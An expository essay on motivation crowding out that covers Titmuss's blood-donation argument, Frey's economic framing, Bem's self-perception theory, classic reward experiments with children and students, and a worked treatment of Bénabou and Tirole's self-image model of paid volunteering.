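# How rewards can crowd out intrinsic motivation: self-inference models, the evidence, and trained machines

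## What it means for a reward to crowd out motivation

Motivation crowding out occurs when a reward for doing something weakens a person's other motives for doing it. A child who likes drawing may draw less for pleasure after winning prizes for it, and a blood donor may lose the wish to give once a clinic offers cash. The motive at risk is intrinsic motivation, the wish to do something for its own sake or for the good it does, apart from any reward. An extrinsic reward is money, a prize, praise or relief from a penalty that a person gets for doing something. Psychologists and economists both began studying the subject around 1970, mostly without reading each other's work, and they still disagree about what causes the effect and how much it matters.

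### Titmuss and the economists

Richard Titmuss, professor of social administration at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Gift Relationship* (1970) that paying for blood makes people less willing to give it, so a country that pays donors could end up with less blood. The history *Blood, Politics, and Social Science* places the book at the end of his long quarrel with the Institute of Economic Affairs, a British think tank that wanted to extend pricing to social services.

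Titmuss compared countries. In *Altruism and Commerce*, a philosopher's defence of Titmuss's book, Singer (1973) reported that England and Wales paid no donors and that donations there rose by 277 percent between 1948 and 1968, enough to keep up with demand. In the United States, commercial blood banks bought blood while other banks took gifts. In *The Gift of Blood*, an essay from the book, Titmuss (1971) reported that the paid share of New York's donations rose from 14 percent in 1952 to 55 percent in 1966, and that the share from unpaid community volunteers fell from 20 percent in 1956 to about 1 percent in 1966. A falling share need not mean fewer volunteers, since paid donations may have grown faster. Singer's national figures are more telling, since they show that American banks relying mainly on unpaid donors collected fewer units in 1967 than in 1961. But the countries differed in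 many ways besides payment, and Singer conceded that the evidence was inconclusive.

Titmuss also held that paid blood was worse, because donors who need the money have a reason to hide an illness. In one American study of 68 heart-surgery patients, 53 percent of those who received mostly commercial blood caught hepatitis, while none of those who received mostly volunteers' blood did. The sample was small, and some of the commercial blood came from a different region. Even if paid blood is worse, payment may only attract different donors, without changing anyone's motives. McLean and Poulton (1986) judged Titmuss's case "badly put and fiercely attacked, but substantially correct", and pointed above all to AIDS. More than half of Britain's severe haemophiliacs had been infected with HIV, almost certainly through imported blood products. This evidence also concerns the quality of blood, not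 whether payment makes people less generous.

The claim about generosity puzzled economists. Robert Solow and Kenneth Arrow both reviewed Titmuss's book, and according to Frey and Jegen (2000) in *Motivation Crowding Theory*, neither could see why a higher price for blood should fail to increase the supply. Arrow reasoned that a market gives people the option of selling blood without taking away the option of giving it. He asked for at least some theory of why the market should reduce altruism. Singer answered with British donors' replies to Titmuss's questionnaire. One donor, a machine operator, had written that nobody can get blood from supermarkets, so people must come forward themselves. Singer argued that once patients can buy blood, they no longer depend on the goodwill of strangers, and the gift loses its point.

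Singer's mechanism affects even donors who were never offered money. Most later research concerns a narrower case, in which the person offered the reward is also the one whose motives change.

The name came two decades later from Bruno Frey, an economist at the University of Zurich. Frey (1993), in *Motivation as a limit to pricing*, wrote that when a principal (the party who sets the reward) pays an agent (the party whose conduct earns it), the payment tends to crowd out the agent's willingness to do the task for its own sake if it injures the agent's sense of recognition, fairness or self-determination. Frey (1994), in *How Intrinsic Motivation is Crowded out and in*, added that the risk is greater when the two parties are closer, the task is more interesting and the agent has more say in it. Economists already used "crowding out" for what happens when government borrowing raises interest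 rates and private investment falls. In that usage only prices change, whereas Frey meant a change in people's preferences. According to Romaniuc (2016), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Economics*, Frey wanted to widen the standard model of a person maximising satisfaction to include motives other than income.

### Two effects of one reward

A reward has a direct effect on conduct by making it more worthwhile. It may also have an indirect effect by changing the person's other motives. Economists usually assume that incentives and other motives do not interact, so that a subsidy adds the same amount of effort whether or not people already care about the cause. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, call this the separability assumption. It fails when a reward crowds out other motives, meaning that it weakens them and its total effect is therefore smaller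 than its direct effect. It also fails when a reward strengthens other motives, which is called crowding in.

Suppose a clinic collects 100 pints of blood a month from unpaid donors, and a payment would by itself bring in 30 more. If the donors' other motives stay the same, the clinic collects 130 pints. If the payment also weakens those motives enough to lose 10 pints, the clinic collects 120. This is partial crowding out, because the payment still raises donations, but by less than 30 pints. Crowding out is net when the payment lowers donations overall, as it would if the loss were 50 pints and the clinic collected 80.

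| Loss through other motives | Pints while the clinic pays | Pints after it stops, if other motives recover | Pints after it stops, if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 130 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 pints (partial crowding out) | 120 | 100 | 90 |
| 50 pints (net crowding out) | 80 | 100 | 50 |

Frey and Jegen put the same point in the language of principal and agent. The agent chooses a level of performance P, which brings a benefit B and a cost C, and both depend on the size of the principal's intervention E. The agent stops where one more unit of performance would cost as much as it brings. It follows that a small increase in E changes the chosen performance by

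(B_PE − C_PE) / (C_PP − B_PP)

where B_PE is the change in the marginal benefit of performing as E rises, and C_PE the change in its marginal cost. The denominator is positive, because benefits flatten out and costs steepen as performance grows, so the numerator decides the direction. A reward lowers the net cost of performing (C_PE is negative), which pushes performance up. If it also spoils the pleasure or pride of performing (B_PE is negative), that pushes performance down. Crowding out is net when the loss of benefit is larger than the saving in cost. Standard theory sets B_PE to zero, and for this reason Arrow and Solow had no place in it for Titmuss's claim.

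A reward can only crowd out motives a person already has, so a dull task is a poor place to look for the effect. Once a reward has completely driven out the other motives, a larger reward increases effort as usual. A small payment can therefore produce less effort than no payment, while a generous one produces more.

Net crowding out is easy to recognise because the rewarded conduct falls, whereas in partial crowding out it still rises, but by less than it otherwise would. To detect partial crowding out, a researcher must estimate the effect the reward would have had on its own. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes did this using an experiment by Irlenbusch and Ruchala, in which 192 German students could contribute to a common fund and, in some conditions, win a bonus for contributing most. Without a bonus, a player interested only in money would have contributed 25 units, but the students contributed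 37 on average. Each unit of bonus then raised contributions by 0.31, compared with the 0.42 expected from purely self-interested players. By this estimate, crowding out removed about a quarter of the bonus's effect at the margin. The estimate is based on only two sizes of bonus and assumes that contributions rise linearly with the bonus.

### Conduct now, conduct later and reported interest

Much confusion in this field comes from treating three different outcomes as one. The easiest to observe is behavior while the reward is on offer. Researchers count pints of blood, hours or contributions and compare them with those of people who weren't offered a reward. The count combines the reward's direct effect with any crowding out, so it can rise even if the reward has weakened other motives.

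An after-effect is the change in conduct or interest once the reward has ended, compared with people who never had one. The comparison group matters because people tire of most tasks, so a fall from their own earlier level could just be boredom. The effect during the reward and the after-effect can go in opposite directions. In the clinic example, when partial crowding out lasts, donations are 120 during the payments and 90 afterwards, so an evaluator who stopped counting when the payments ended would call the scheme a success.

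Psychologists measure after-effects mainly with a free-choice period, which Edward Deci used in his puzzle experiments of the early 1970s. After the subjects have worked on a task, some for pay and some not, the experimenter makes an excuse to leave the room. The subjects can then continue the task or do something else, without pay either way. Someone secretly times how long they spend on the task, and psychologists use that time as the measure of intrinsic motivation. The timing must be secret because subjects who knew they were being observed might continue out of politeness.

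Researchers measure reported interest by asking subjects how much they enjoyed the task or whether they would do it again. These answers are easy to collect, and they reflect enjoyment more directly than timing how long subjects continue the task. But subjects may give the answer they think is proper, and someone can report enjoying a puzzle as much as before and still stop working on it. A finding on one measure may therefore not hold for the other.

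Even a clear after-effect can have more than one explanation. Frey and Jegen retell a fable about a Jewish tailor whom a gang came to jeer at every day. He paid them a dime each to jeer, then a nickel the next day, and on the third day he offered a penny. They said they would not jeer for so little and left for good. The dimes may have replaced malice as their reason for coming, or they may have hated him as much as ever and resented the pay cut, and either would explain why they stopped.

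### How an observer infers a motive

Several explanations of crowding out depend on someone inferring why a person acted. The standard model of such reasoning is a Bayesian observer, who revises beliefs by the rules of probability. In a hypothetical town, half the people care about patients and half do not. Without payment, 8 in 10 of those who care give blood, and 2 in 10 of the rest do so for some other reason, such as a dare or a morning off work. Eight of every ten donors care, so an observer who sees a stranger give blood should put the chance that this person cares at 80 percent. When the clinic pays, 9 in 10 of those who care give blood, along with 6 in 10 of the rest. Now nine of every fifteen donors care, and the chance drops to 60 percent. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely people with the motive are to give than people without it, and payment narrows that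 gap. Psychologists call this pattern discounting, which means giving less weight to one possible cause of an act when another sufficient cause is present. The payment has changed only what an observer can infer from a donation, not how much anyone in the town cares. To explain crowding out, one must also assume that somebody's belief about the motive changes what people go on to do.

### Four positions

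An anecdote that the economist Thomas Schelling shared with Bowles and Polanía-Reyes helps distinguish the explanations. In the early 1950s he was on the President's staff, and Friday meetings at the White House often ran so late that the chairman proposed continuing on Saturday morning. Nobody objected, since the work was important and made them feel important. Then the President ordered overtime pay for Saturdays, and the Saturday meetings almost stopped.

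According to the self-inference view, people infer their own motives partly from what they do. When they act for pay, they attribute their actions to the pay and see themselves as less devoted. Schelling's colleagues would have come to believe that they gave up their Saturdays for the money.

One view is that people infer from the offer what the payer must know or believe to have made it. The staff would have inferred from the overtime order that their superiors regarded Saturday work as a burden, or doubted that anyone would do it willingly.

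Those who stress loss of autonomy hold that people want to feel they decide for themselves, and that a reward they experience as control spoils the activity. On this view, overtime pay turned coming in on Saturday from the staff's own choice into compliance.

Sceptics think the effect is small, confined to special conditions, or an artefact of how researchers design and count their studies. They could point out that overtime pay also gave the chairman a reason to stop calling Saturday meetings, because each one now cost the office money.

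These explanations differ in whether the rewarded person draws an inference, and about what. Under self-inference, he draws a conclusion about himself, and under inference from the offer, he draws one about the payer or the task. The autonomy view requires only that he feel controlled, not that he infer anyone's motives. Economists' surveys tend to blur these differences. Frey and Jegen, and Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, both classify "overjustification", the psychologists' word for loss of interest after an expected reward, as lost self-determination. In principle, a lottery that decides who gets paid could separate self-inference from inference from the offer. The payment would reveal nothing about the task or the payer's opinion of the worker, but it would still be a sufficient reason for working, so self-inference should occur as usual.

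They also differ over whether the effect outlasts the reward. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes illustrate the distinction with their own diet as residents of Italy. If they go back to potatoes after leaving, their taste for pasta depended on being there, and if they keep eating pasta, their tastes have changed. They class the effects of what an offer signals, and of resentment of control, as reversible. That seems too quick, because a worker who has concluded from an offer that the job is unpleasant, or from his own conduct that he works for money, has no obvious reason to forget it when the payments stop. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes do allow that a persistent effect can have more than one explanation.

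Researchers disagree most about how large the effect is in practice. Frey and Jegen found the evidence compelling in 2000, although a rival review of the psychological experiments had called the effect "largely a myth" and a survey of incentives in firms had found little conclusive evidence of it. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes reviewed fifty economic experiments and found that crowding out was common and crowding in was rarer. But nearly all of those experiments involved sharing or cooperation, where people already have generous motives. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes acknowledge that we can learn little from such games about shopping or cleaning hotel rooms.

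## How people infer their motives from their own behaviour

The self-inference view starts from the work of Daryl Bem, an American social psychologist. In *Self-Perception* (1967) and *Self-Perception Theory* (1972), he argued that people often cannot observe their attitudes directly, so they infer them as a stranger would, from what they do and the circumstances in which they do it. A man asked whether he likes brown bread may answer that he must, because he is always eating it.

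Bem argued that people infer their inner states from their behaviour only to the extent that internal cues, such as feelings and memories, are weak or ambiguous. A man with toothache, for example, feels the pain and does not need to infer it from his visit to the dentist. Shelly Chaiken and Mark Baldwin (1981) tested this idea with a questionnaire whose wording led some students to report many acts that help the environment, and others to report many that harm it. Students with poorly formed views then described their attitudes in line with the acts they had just reported, while those with settled views hardly changed.

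Discounting explains the role of the reward. Harold Kelley made discounting a general principle in the early 1970s. *The processes of causal attribution* (Kelley, 1973) set out a theory of causal explanation that covers people's judgements of themselves as well as of others.

People may discount other causes more than they should. The Bayesian observer of the blood donors became less sure that a paid donor cared about patients, but still thought it more likely than not. *Discounting in Multicausal Attribution* cites two experiments in which people who knew that one cause was present were confident that the other was absent. The suggested explanation is that people stop looking once they have found enough causes to explain an event, and ignore or dismiss the rest. If people judge their own motives this way, a small prize could greatly weaken their belief that they are interested in an activity.

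A four-year-old girl draws most mornings without being given anything for it, so the only evident explanation is that she likes drawing. One day a visitor promises her a certificate if she draws a picture, and she draws one, as she probably would have done anyway. When she next sees the pens, she remembers drawing for the certificate. Because the certificate is enough to explain why she drew, she gives less weight to her liking for drawing. If her enjoyment is not vivid enough to correct her, she concludes that she draws for certificates. Nobody is offering one this time, so she plays with the blocks instead.

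The theory requires the girl to treat the certificate as a reason for drawing, discount her liking for drawing because of it, and then act on that conclusion. She must also give her earlier mornings of unrewarded drawing less weight than the recent rewarded one. Each step is plausible, but an experiment that records only how long she draws tests them all at once.

### One dollar and twenty dollars

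Bem developed his theory partly to explain differently an experiment that other psychologists thought they already understood. In *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) had 71 male students at Stanford University spend an hour on deliberately dull work. Each student spent half an hour filling a tray with spools, emptying it and filling it again, then half an hour turning 48 pegs a quarter turn at a time.

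The experimenter then told some of the students that his usual assistant was away. He offered each of them either one dollar or twenty dollars (more than two hundred today) to be on call in future and to tell the next subject, a young woman, that the tasks had been enjoyable. He did not ask students in a control group to do this. Afterwards an interviewer, who claimed to be evaluating experiments for the psychology department, asked all the students what they had really thought of the tasks.

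| Average rating, from −5 to +5 | Control | One dollar | Twenty dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment of the tasks | −0.45 | +1.35 | −0.05 |
| Wish to take part in a similar experiment | −0.62 | +1.20 | −0.25 |

The students who were paid one dollar rated the tasks as more enjoyable than those who were paid twenty, and a difference that large would arise by chance about three times in a hundred. Their answers about taking part again followed the same pattern, but the difference between the two paid groups was far from statistically significant.

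Leon Festinger's own explanation was cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding two thoughts that do not fit together. A student who found the pegs boring and has just called them fun holds two such thoughts, and he can reduce the discomfort by deciding that the pegs were quite fun after all. Festinger and Carlsmith expressed the amount of dissonance as a function of D / (D + C), where D is the weight of the thoughts that conflict with what the student said and C is the weight of those that support it. Suppose D is 4. The ratio is 0.8 if one dollar gives a C of 1, and 0.25 if twenty dollars gives a C of 12. The student who was paid twenty dollars has a good excuse for his lie, so he has little need to change his opinion.

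Bem's explanation doesn't assume that the students felt any discomfort. The student who got a dollar observes that he praised the tasks and that a dollar is a poor reason for doing so, and he infers that he must have liked them. The student who got twenty dollars has an obvious reason for his praise, so he can't infer from it whether he liked the tasks.

To show that observation alone could produce the pattern, Bem had other students listen to a description of one of Festinger and Carlsmith's subjects and guess how much that subject had enjoyed the work. Their guesses averaged about −1.6 for a control subject, +0.5 for a man paid one dollar and −2.0 for a man paid twenty. These were all lower than the subjects' own ratings, but the one-dollar man was again rated well above the others, even by students who had not lied to anyone. Wegner and Finstuen (1977) found that observers who concentrated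 on the actor based their judgements on how intrinsically motivated he seemed, while those who concentrated on his situation based theirs on extrinsic motivation. What a person infers from his own behaviour may similarly depend on what he is paying attention to.

Psychologists spent years looking for an experiment that would decide between dissonance theory and Bem's account. One idea was to remind people of their original opinion before measuring the new one. If dissonance theory is right, the reminder should make the conflict more noticeable and increase the change of opinion. If Bem is right, it should strengthen the internal cues and reduce the change. Greenwald (1975) argued that such tests could not be decisive because the two theories do not make clearly contradictory predictions. Dissonance theorists could just as well expect people to defend an opinion they have just recalled, and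 so change it less.

Evidence on discomfort was more helpful in distinguishing dissonance from self-perception. Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper (1974), in *Dissonance and the Pill*, gave people a harmless pill before they wrote an essay against their own views. Those who were told the pill would make them tense did not change their opinions, presumably because they blamed the pill for their unease. Unease should not matter if people just infer their opinions from their behaviour. Russell Fazio, Zanna and Cooper (1977) then found that dissonance explained opinion change when people argued for positions they rejected, while self-perception explained it when they argued for positions close to their own.

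This division of labour helps the self-inference view of rewards. A child who likes drawing and draws for a prize has not acted against her attitudes, so she has no dissonance to reduce. However, the prize gives her a new explanation for why she drew.

The one-dollar experiment is weaker support than its fame suggests. The students who got twenty dollars did not rate the tasks lower than the control group did, so the money did not reduce any existing interest, and there was hardly any to reduce. The sample was also small, with 20 students in each group after the researchers excluded 11 others who were suspicious, refused the money or revealed the deception. Seven of those came from the one-dollar group and four from the twenty-dollar group. If all 11 had rated the tasks as the control group did, including them would cut the gap between the paid groups from 1.40 points to 1.00.

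David Vaidis, Willem Sleegers and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test of a related design, with 39 laboratories and 4,898 participants. The participants wrote essays that contradicted their own opinions, and the researchers told some of them that they were free to refuse. Writing these essays shifted people's opinions more than writing about something neutral did, but freedom to refuse made no significant difference. The study varied choice rather than payment, so it does not directly repeat Festinger and Carlsmith's, but its result is still hard to reconcile with both explanations. People who were ordered to write had a sufficient reason for writing, so they should have discounted their essays as evidence of what they believed.

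### The preschool experiment

In *Undermining Children's Intrinsic Interest with Extrinsic Reward*, Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett (1973) extended self-inference from dull tasks to ones people already like. If too small a reward for a dull task leads people to infer that they enjoy it, an unnecessary reward for a task they like might lead them to infer that they don't. They called this the overjustification hypothesis.

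The study took place at a nursery school on the Stanford campus, with children between three and five years old. Teachers first put out felt-tip pens and paper during free play, while observers behind a one-way mirror recorded which children used them. Only children who had shown an interest in drawing went on to the experiment, and the results come from 51 of them.

An experimenter then invited each child to a separate room to draw for about six minutes. He showed the children in the expected-reward group a "Good Player" certificate, with a gold star and a ribbon, and asked whether they would like to win one by drawing. Children in the unexpected-reward group were not told about the certificate but received the same one after drawing. The remaining children neither expected nor received a reward.

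One to two weeks later, the teachers put the pens out again in the classroom but offered no certificates. The observers, who did not know each child's group, recorded how much of the free play time each child spent drawing.

| Group | Children | Share of free play spent drawing |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 18 | 8.6% |
| Unexpected reward | 18 | 18.1% |
| No reward | 15 | 16.7% |

Children who had drawn for the certificate now spent about half as much time drawing as the others. Their pictures from the session itself were also worse. Judges who did not know which group each child was in rated them at 2.2 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.9 for the unexpected-reward group and 2.7 for the children without a reward.

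The unexpected-reward group makes the experiment much more informative than a comparison of reward with no reward. These children got the same certificate, from the same adult and for the same activity, as the children who expected one. If certificates made drawing seem childish, or if children who had just won something felt no need to go on, both groups should have lost interest. But children who first heard of the certificate after drawing could not have drawn to get it. The self-inference view predicts that interest falls only when the reward could explain the behaviour, and only the children who expected the certificate lost interest.

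The comparison rules out explanations based on receiving a reward, but it does not show which explanation based on working for one is correct. Only the expected-reward children heard an adult offer a prize for drawing, which might have suggested to them that drawing was a chore. They were also the only ones who could have felt pushed into drawing, or who could have rushed their pictures to get the certificate and enjoyed the pens less as a result. Their poorer drawings are consistent with all of these explanations.

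### Conditions for the effect

Lepper, Corpus and Iyengar (2005) summarise the early experiments as showing that rewards can undermine existing interest when they are superfluous (the person would have acted without them), salient and contingent on the activity. These conditions follow from the self-inference view. Someone who dislikes the activity has no interest to discount, and people cannot explain their behaviour by a reward they never noticed or would have received whatever they did.

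The last condition is in tension with Bem's own. The child must like drawing enough to have interest to lose, yet be unsure enough of her feelings to infer them from her behaviour. A child who loves drawing should stay interested despite a reward, because she can tell directly that she enjoys it. *On the Self-Perception Explanation of the Overjustification Effect* (Fazio, 1981) tested this by reminding some preschool children of their earlier interest in the activity. An expected reward did not reduce interest among the children who were reminded. This is among the better evidence for Bem's theory, because it is not obvious why a reminder would make a prize less distracting. The result less clearly favours self-perception over the autonomy view, since a child who remembers choosing an activity may also feel less controlled by the prize.

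The theory also applies mainly to the period after the reward ends. People must act before they can infer anything from the act, and while a prize is on offer, it remains a reason to continue. A lasting loss of interest is plausible because a child who thinks she does not care for drawing will draw less and have fewer chances to find out she was wrong. But if she draws without a prize, she has new evidence that she likes it, and her interest should recover. The preschool experiment followed the children for a couple of weeks at most, which is too short to tell whether the loss lasts.

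### Whether people make the inference

Few experiments have observed people inferring their motives from their behaviour. Researchers offer a reward, measure later behaviour, and assume that the inference took place in between. Asking people directly whether they enjoyed the task and why they did it has produced disappointing answers. Nisbett, one of the preschool experimenters, argued with Timothy Wilson in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that experiments of this kind often change what people do without changing what they report about themselves. If the reward works by changing people's beliefs about their own interest, it is strange that those beliefs are harder to detect than the change in behaviour.

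Quattrone (1985), in *On the Congruity Between Internal States and Action*, disputed this. He pointed out that the complaint includes a further claim, that such experiments only weakly affect what people report, and argued that the evidence did not support it. Bem's theory also does not require people to be aware of their reasoning, so their failure to describe it does not refute him. But if people can't report the inference, the theory is harder to test, because the remaining evidence is that they behave as if they had made it, and people who simply felt controlled might behave the same way.

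A better approach interferes with the inference while leaving the reward alone. In *Attribution of Causality and the Overjustification Effect*, Thane Pittman, Eric Cooper and Timothy Smith (1977) paid people to play a game and gave them false readings of their bodily reactions. Some readings suggested that the players were responding to the game, others to the money. Players who believed that the game interested them kept more of their interest after the payments stopped. Since all of them were paid, the difference must come from what they were led to believe about themselves. The result shows that a belief about one's motives can affect later conduct, as the self-inference view requires, but not that people usually form such a belief when no experimenter suggests it.

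### Children too young to discount

The most famous evidence comes from children who may be too young to reason as the theory requires. Developmental studies in the 1970s, including those of Michael Smith (1975) and of Rachel Karniol and Michael Ross (1976), found that discounting appears between the second and fourth years of American primary school, at roughly seven to ten years old. Many younger children in Karniol and Ross's study instead thought that a child who got a prize for playing with a toy must have liked the toy more. If the nursery children reasoned this way, the certificates should have made them keener on drawing.

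Lepper, Gerald Sagotsky, Janet Dafoe and Greene (1982) suggested that small children use a simpler rule. In *Consequences of Superfluous Social Constraints*, they told preschool children about a mother who served two invented foods, hupe and hule, and allowed her child to have one only after eating the other. The children guessed that the food that had to be eaten first tasted worse. They could have learned this rule from having to finish their vegetables before getting pudding.

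The researchers then made one drawing activity a condition for another. Children who had to use pastels to earn a turn with felt-tip pens later played less with the pastels, and those who had to use the pens to earn the pastels later played less with the pens. Children who did both activities in turn, without any condition, showed no such decline. An adult can therefore reduce children's interest in an activity without offering a prize, by making it a condition for another that is equally attractive.

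This defends the idea that young children draw an inference, but it somewhat weakens the self-inference view. "The food I must eat first is the nasty one" is a conclusion about food. A child who applies the rule to pastels learns from the adult's condition that pastels are probably dull, and need not learn anything about her own motives. This fits the view that people infer things from the offer.

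Adults can also draw inferences from the offer of a reward. When people are paid to defend an opinion they already hold, they may come to hold it less firmly. The popular explanation is self-perception, but Sivacek (1980), in *An Incentive-Aroused Suspicion Analysis of the Overjustification Effect*, proposed that the money arouses suspicion, because a person offered money to say what he already believes has good reason to wonder whether something is wrong.

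### Distraction and control

Rewards do not seem to reduce children's interest in an activity merely by distracting them from it. In *Salience of Reward and Intrinsic Motivation*, Michael Ross (1975) had preschool children play a drum for a reward, telling some to think about the reward as they played and others to think about snow. Those who thought about the reward later played less than unrewarded children, but those who thought about snow did not. Taking the children's minds off the reward even appeared to protect their interest. Impatience is harder to rule out as the cause, because a child waiting for a prize wants the activity to end, while a child thinking about snow does not.

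Not every study of children found that rewards reduced interest. Feingold and Mahoney (1975) gave children tokens for a play activity, and the children's interest did not fall after the tokens stopped. Pooled results from many laboratories, discussed with the autonomy theory, are a better guide to how often the effect occurs than any of these small experiments.

The most serious rival to self-inference remains the autonomy view, which holds that people lose interest in an activity when they feel controlled. In *Turning Play into Work*, Lepper and Greene (1975) told some preschool children that they would be watched on camera while they solved puzzles. These children later showed less interest in the puzzles, even when they had expected no reward. The autonomy view explains this easily, since few people enjoy being watched. A defender of self-inference can reply that the camera also gave the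 children a reason for working, which led them to discount their own interest. Defenders can nearly always make this reply, because almost anything that makes a person feel controlled also supplies an outside reason for acting.

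## The self-image model of rewards for good deeds

If people infer their motives from their behaviour, as Bem thought, they can also predict what they will infer. They may then choose an act partly for what they will learn from it about their own character, which economists call self-signalling. A woman who wants to think of herself as generous, for example, may give blood partly so that she can look back on having done it. If the clinic pays her, the donation will be weaker evidence of her generosity. She knows this in advance, so the payment takes away one of her reasons for going.

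The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole developed the main formal model of this idea in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006). They begin with people who care what others think of them, then argue that the same equations fit a person who cares what he thinks of himself. The first version is easier to follow, so this section starts with it.

### Three reasons to volunteer

Suppose a charity pays its volunteers y for each hour, and each person chooses a number of hours, a. People differ in how much they care about the cause, v_a, and in how much they value money, v_y. Each person knows his own two values, but nobody else can see them. Volunteering also has a cost, C(a), in effort and lost time. Someone with no concern for his reputation would choose a to maximise

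(v_a + v_y·y)·a − C(a)

and if he valued money at all, a higher reward would lead him to volunteer more.

Bénabou and Tirole then add the conclusions that observers draw. An observer who sees how many hours someone works, and knows the rate of pay, can estimate how much that person cares about the cause, E(v_a | a, y), and how much he values money, E(v_y | a, y). People like to seem caring and dislike seeming greedy, so the full payoff is

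(v_a + v_y·y)·a − C(a) + μ_a·E(v_a | a, y) − μ_y·E(v_y | a, y)

The weights μ_a and μ_y measure how much a person cares about each impression, and they grow with the number of people who will hear what he did. He now has intrinsic, material and reputational reasons to volunteer. A reward adds to the material reason, but it also changes what observers can infer from the hours he volunteers.

To work out how much people volunteer, Bénabou and Tirole set the cost at ka²/2, so that each further hour costs more than the one before. A person stops when another hour costs him as much as it brings:

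k·a = v_a + v_y·y + r

where r is the value of the improvement in his reputation from one more hour.

### What a paid hour reveals

An observer who knows k, y and r can calculate the sum v_a + v_y·y from someone's hours. If the work is unpaid, y is zero and the sum is v_a, so the observer learns exactly how much the person cares about the cause. The observer can still calculate the sum when the work is paid, but can't tell how much of it comes from concern for the cause and how much from interest in the money.

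He can only make the best guess. Suppose that v_a and v_y are independent of each other and that each follows a normal distribution, with standard deviations σ_a and σ_y. If someone's sum is above the average, the observer should attribute a fixed share of the excess to concern for the cause. That share is

ρ(y) = σ_a² / (σ_a² + y²σ_y²) = 1 / (1 + θ²y²), where θ = σ_y/σ_a

ρ equals the share of the variation in people's hours that comes from differences in how much they care. θ is the ratio of how widely people differ in their taste for money to how widely they differ in their concern for the cause. As the reward rises, ρ falls from 1 towards 0, and this fall quantifies the discounting that psychologists describe.

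Ruth and Carl volunteer in a population where v_a averages 4 with a standard deviation of 2, and v_y averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.4, so θ is 0.2. Ruth cares more than most people about the cause (her v_a is 6) and has an average interest in money. Carl has an average concern for the cause but likes money more than most (his v_y is 1.4). Without pay, Ruth works longer than Carl, and everyone can tell it is because she cares more about the cause. At a reward of 5, her sum is 6 + 5 and his is 4 + 7, so they work the same hours. The average sum is 9 and ρ is one half, so an observer estimates v_a at 5 for both of them, which gives Ruth less credit than she deserves and Carl more.

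The discounting depends on people valuing money differently. If everyone valued it equally, θ would be zero and ρ would stay at 1 whatever the charity paid. An observer would know how many hours the pay accounted for, subtract them, and work out how much each person cared. Bénabou and Tirole's observer discounts because he doesn't know who worked for the money, whereas Kelley's discounting requires only a sufficient reward.

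The effect of a reward on ρ also depends on whether the two values go together. If the people who care most about the cause also value money most, ρ falls faster, because a long day's work is then less distinctive evidence of caring. If the two values are perfectly opposed, ρ at first rises with the reward, so the reward strengthens the reputational motive and there is crowding in. With θ at 0.2 and a reward of 1, ρ is 0.83 when the values move together perfectly, 0.96 when they are independent and 1.25 when they are perfectly opposed.

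### When a reward backfires

One more hour of work raises the observer's estimate of the sum by k, and therefore raises his estimate of v_a by k·ρ(y). The person values this improvement at μ_a·k·ρ(y), which is the r in the earlier equation. Leaving the fear of seeming greedy aside for the moment, putting this value into the equation, dividing by k and averaging over everyone gives

average hours = (mean v_a + mean v_y·y)/k + μ_a·ρ(y)

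A higher reward increases the first term and reduces the second. Whether people end up doing more depends on which change is larger.

Bénabou and Tirole plot this equation with a mean v_a of 4, a mean v_y of 1, a θ of 0.2, no concern about greed, and several values of μ_a up to 14.6. When μ_a is 14.6 and k is 1, the hours divide as follows.

| Reward per hour | Hours from concern for the cause | Hours from pay | Hours from reputation | Average total |
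|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 14.6 | 18.6 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 14.0 | 19.0 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 7.3 | 16.3 |
| 7 | 4 | 7 | 4.9 | 15.9 |
| 10 | 4 | 10 | 2.9 | 16.9 |
| 15 | 4 | 15 | 1.5 | 20.5 |

At a reward of 1, crowding out is partial, because pay adds an hour of help and the weaker reputational motive removes a little over half an hour. At a reward of 7, crowding out is net, because pay adds seven hours but the weaker reputational motive removes almost ten. Any reward between about 2 and 12.6 leaves the charity with less help than it had with no reward. Above that range, crowding out is partial again, because hardly any reputational motive is left to lose.

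The general condition for a further increase in the reward to reduce hours, again without a concern about greed, is

mean v_y / k < μ_a·2θ²y / (1 + θ²y²)²

The left side is the hours gained from one more unit of pay, and the right side is the hours lost through reputation. The right side is small when rewards are very low, because they hardly obscure anyone's motives, and when rewards are very high, because motives are already obscured. So if raising pay reduces hours, it does so at intermediate rewards.

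This condition on the slope is easier to meet than the one that matters to a charity deciding whether to pay at all. In the example, hours fall over some range of rewards once μ_a is above about 7.7, but a reward yields fewer hours than no reward only if μ_a is above 10. Between those values, hours dip as the reward increases but never drop below their unpaid level.

An image weight of 10 is a demanding requirement, because it means that reputation accounts for 10 of the 14 hours the average person gives unpaid. The requirement is weaker if people differ more in how they value money. With θ at 1 instead of 0.2, reputation needs to account for only 2 hours out of 6. The model therefore shows that net crowding out is possible among rational people, but its likelihood depends on a ratio that the theory doesn't determine. The exact turning points are also not very reliable, since Bénabou and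 Tirole describe the normal distributions, which allow some people to have negative values, as local approximations.

The fall in hours is uneven. At a reward of 5, everyone loses 7.3 hours of reputational motive and gains 5 times their own v_y, so hours fall for anyone whose v_y is below 1.46. That is about seven people in eight if the standard deviation of v_y is 0.4. The remaining eighth, who value money most, work more than before. The charity therefore relies more on people who want the money, much as Titmuss feared would happen with blood donation, even though nobody cares any less about the cause.

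The model also predicts that people who care more about their image will do more good deeds without pay and react worse to an offer of payment. Bénabou and Tirole find this pattern in an experiment in which payment put off female blood donors but not male ones, though the result fits the prediction only if women care more than men about seeming compassionate.

### Very small rewards

In the example, the smallest rewards help. Some experimenters have found the opposite, with a sharp drop as soon as any money appears, and to explain it Bénabou and Tirole bring back the fear of seeming greedy. This subtracts μ_y·χ(y) from everyone's hours, where

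χ(y) = θ²y / (1 + θ²y²)

The effect of the first unit of reward is then (mean v_y)/k − μ_y·θ². If people differ much more in their taste for money than in their concern for the cause, θ² is large, and a small reward reduces good deeds even when people only mildly dislike seeming greedy.

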